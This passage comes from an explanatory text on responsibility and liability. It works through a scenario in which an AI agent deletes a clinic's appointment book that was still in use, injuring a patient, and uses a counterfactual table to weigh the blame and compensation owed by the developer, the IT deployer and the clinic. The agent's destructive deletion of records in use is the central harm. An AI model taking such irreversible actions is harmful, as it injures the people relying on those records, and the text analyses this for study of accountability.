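Suppose the contract says the clinic must check every deletion. The two sides may still disagree about whether this was a reasonable job to give Nora, which is a question about norms. Porter and colleagues propose four tests for such a job. It should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. Nora's job fails the third test if she had no way to find out what the item was. If she could have asked the IT company, the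 job was achievable, and the clinic bears some responsibility. Even then, the company had little reason to rely on the approval of someone who could not read the list.

Porter and colleagues warn that the person nearest to an AI system tends to bear the blame and legal liability for everyone else's failures. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber despite well-documented engineering failures. Nora has a better excuse than the driver, because she could not have found out what the item was by reading the list more closely, while watching the road more closely would have helped the driver.

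In a different dispute, Declan says the developer is responsible for his injury, and the developer replies that it did nothing wrong. Both may be right if Declan means that the developer should pay and the developer means that it is not to blame. Lagnado and Gerstenberg say it is an open question how far ordinary people separate answering for an outcome from being liable for it, so the two sides may not notice that they mean different things. If Declan is asking for compensation, they need to discuss who should bear the loss, not who was at fault.

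### Changing one fact at a time

Each of the last three columns of the next table changes one fact in the original story. The agent has no row because none of the changes affects its abilities, so the verdicts about it stay the same.

| Question | Original case | The developer had test reports | The deployer had removed the approval step | Nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the developer to blame? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | No |
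| Must it compensate Declan? | Yes, if the agent was defective | Yes, if the agent was defective or the developer negligent | Yes, if the agent was defective | Probably not |
| Is the deployer to blame? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and more so | Yes, for the backup |
| Must it compensate Declan? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Is the clinic to blame? | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Must it compensate Declan? | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |

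The answers about compensation are less certain than they look in a table. For example, an Irish court would first have to accept that an IT company owes a duty of care to its client's patients.

Suppose the developer's test reports showed that the agent had deleted records still in use in 3 of 10,000 runs, and the developer released it without fixing the fault or warning anyone. If 1,000 customers each ran the agent 100 times, the developer should have expected about 30 such deletions. The causes of Declan's injury are the same as before, since the agent did the same thing. But the developer now answers for the injury and is indirectly to blame for it.

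The developer's legal position changes less than its moral position. Under the new European product liability rules, Declan was already entitled to compensation if the agent was defective. The reports would help him prove the defect, and he could also sue for negligence.

Such a developer's bad conduct should not reduce the IT company's blame, because the company left the backup just as exposed as before. The company might still look better by comparison, as Henry Brown did to Carro and Lagnado's participants.

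**The approval step.** Suppose instead that the IT company had switched off the agent's requests for approval because its clients found them annoying. Nora gives the agent its task and hears nothing more until the appointment book is gone. The clinic is no longer to blame, unless it knew the approval step was missing and should have objected. The IT company is more to blame, because it removed a precaution for convenience.

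Removing the step probably did Declan no harm. In the original story Nora approved the list that included the appointment book, so she would probably have approved it here too. In a negligence claim, Declan has to show that the breach of duty caused his injury, so his lawyer would do better to rely on the exposed backup. The company can still be blamed for switching off the step even if doing so did not harm Declan, because it had no reason to think the step was useless.

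The clinic therefore benefits from a kind of luck that Nagel described. Nora was no more careful than in the original story, but she never faced the request she would have approved.

Suppose that no AI agent had ever deleted important records and that no test could have revealed the danger, although few companies could now claim that nobody could have known about it. The developer is then not to blame, and it probably owes no compensation unless Ireland has removed the defence for undiscoverable defects. The clinic is not to blame either, because Nora had no reason to suspect the list. The clinic still has to find its patients, explain what happened and treat them as soon as possible.

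The verdict on the IT company stays the same. People kept separate backups long before there were AI agents, because fires, thieves and clumsy employees also destroy records. The company did not need to foresee how the clinic would lose its appointment book to know that it should keep a copy somewhere safe. It is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as in the case of the boy burned in Edinburgh.

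For nobody to be to blame, a second fact must also change. Suppose the company did keep a separate backup, but it failed because of a fault that nobody could have found. All four parties would still be causes of Declan's injury and would have the same duties, but none of them would answer for it.

The IT company may still owe the clinic damages, however careful it was, if it promised in its contract to restore any lost data within a day, because it has broken that promise. But Porter and colleagues note that contractual duties are almost always owed only to the other party to the contract. The clinic could then recover the cost of rebuilding its appointment book, while Declan might get nothing for the loss of his sight.
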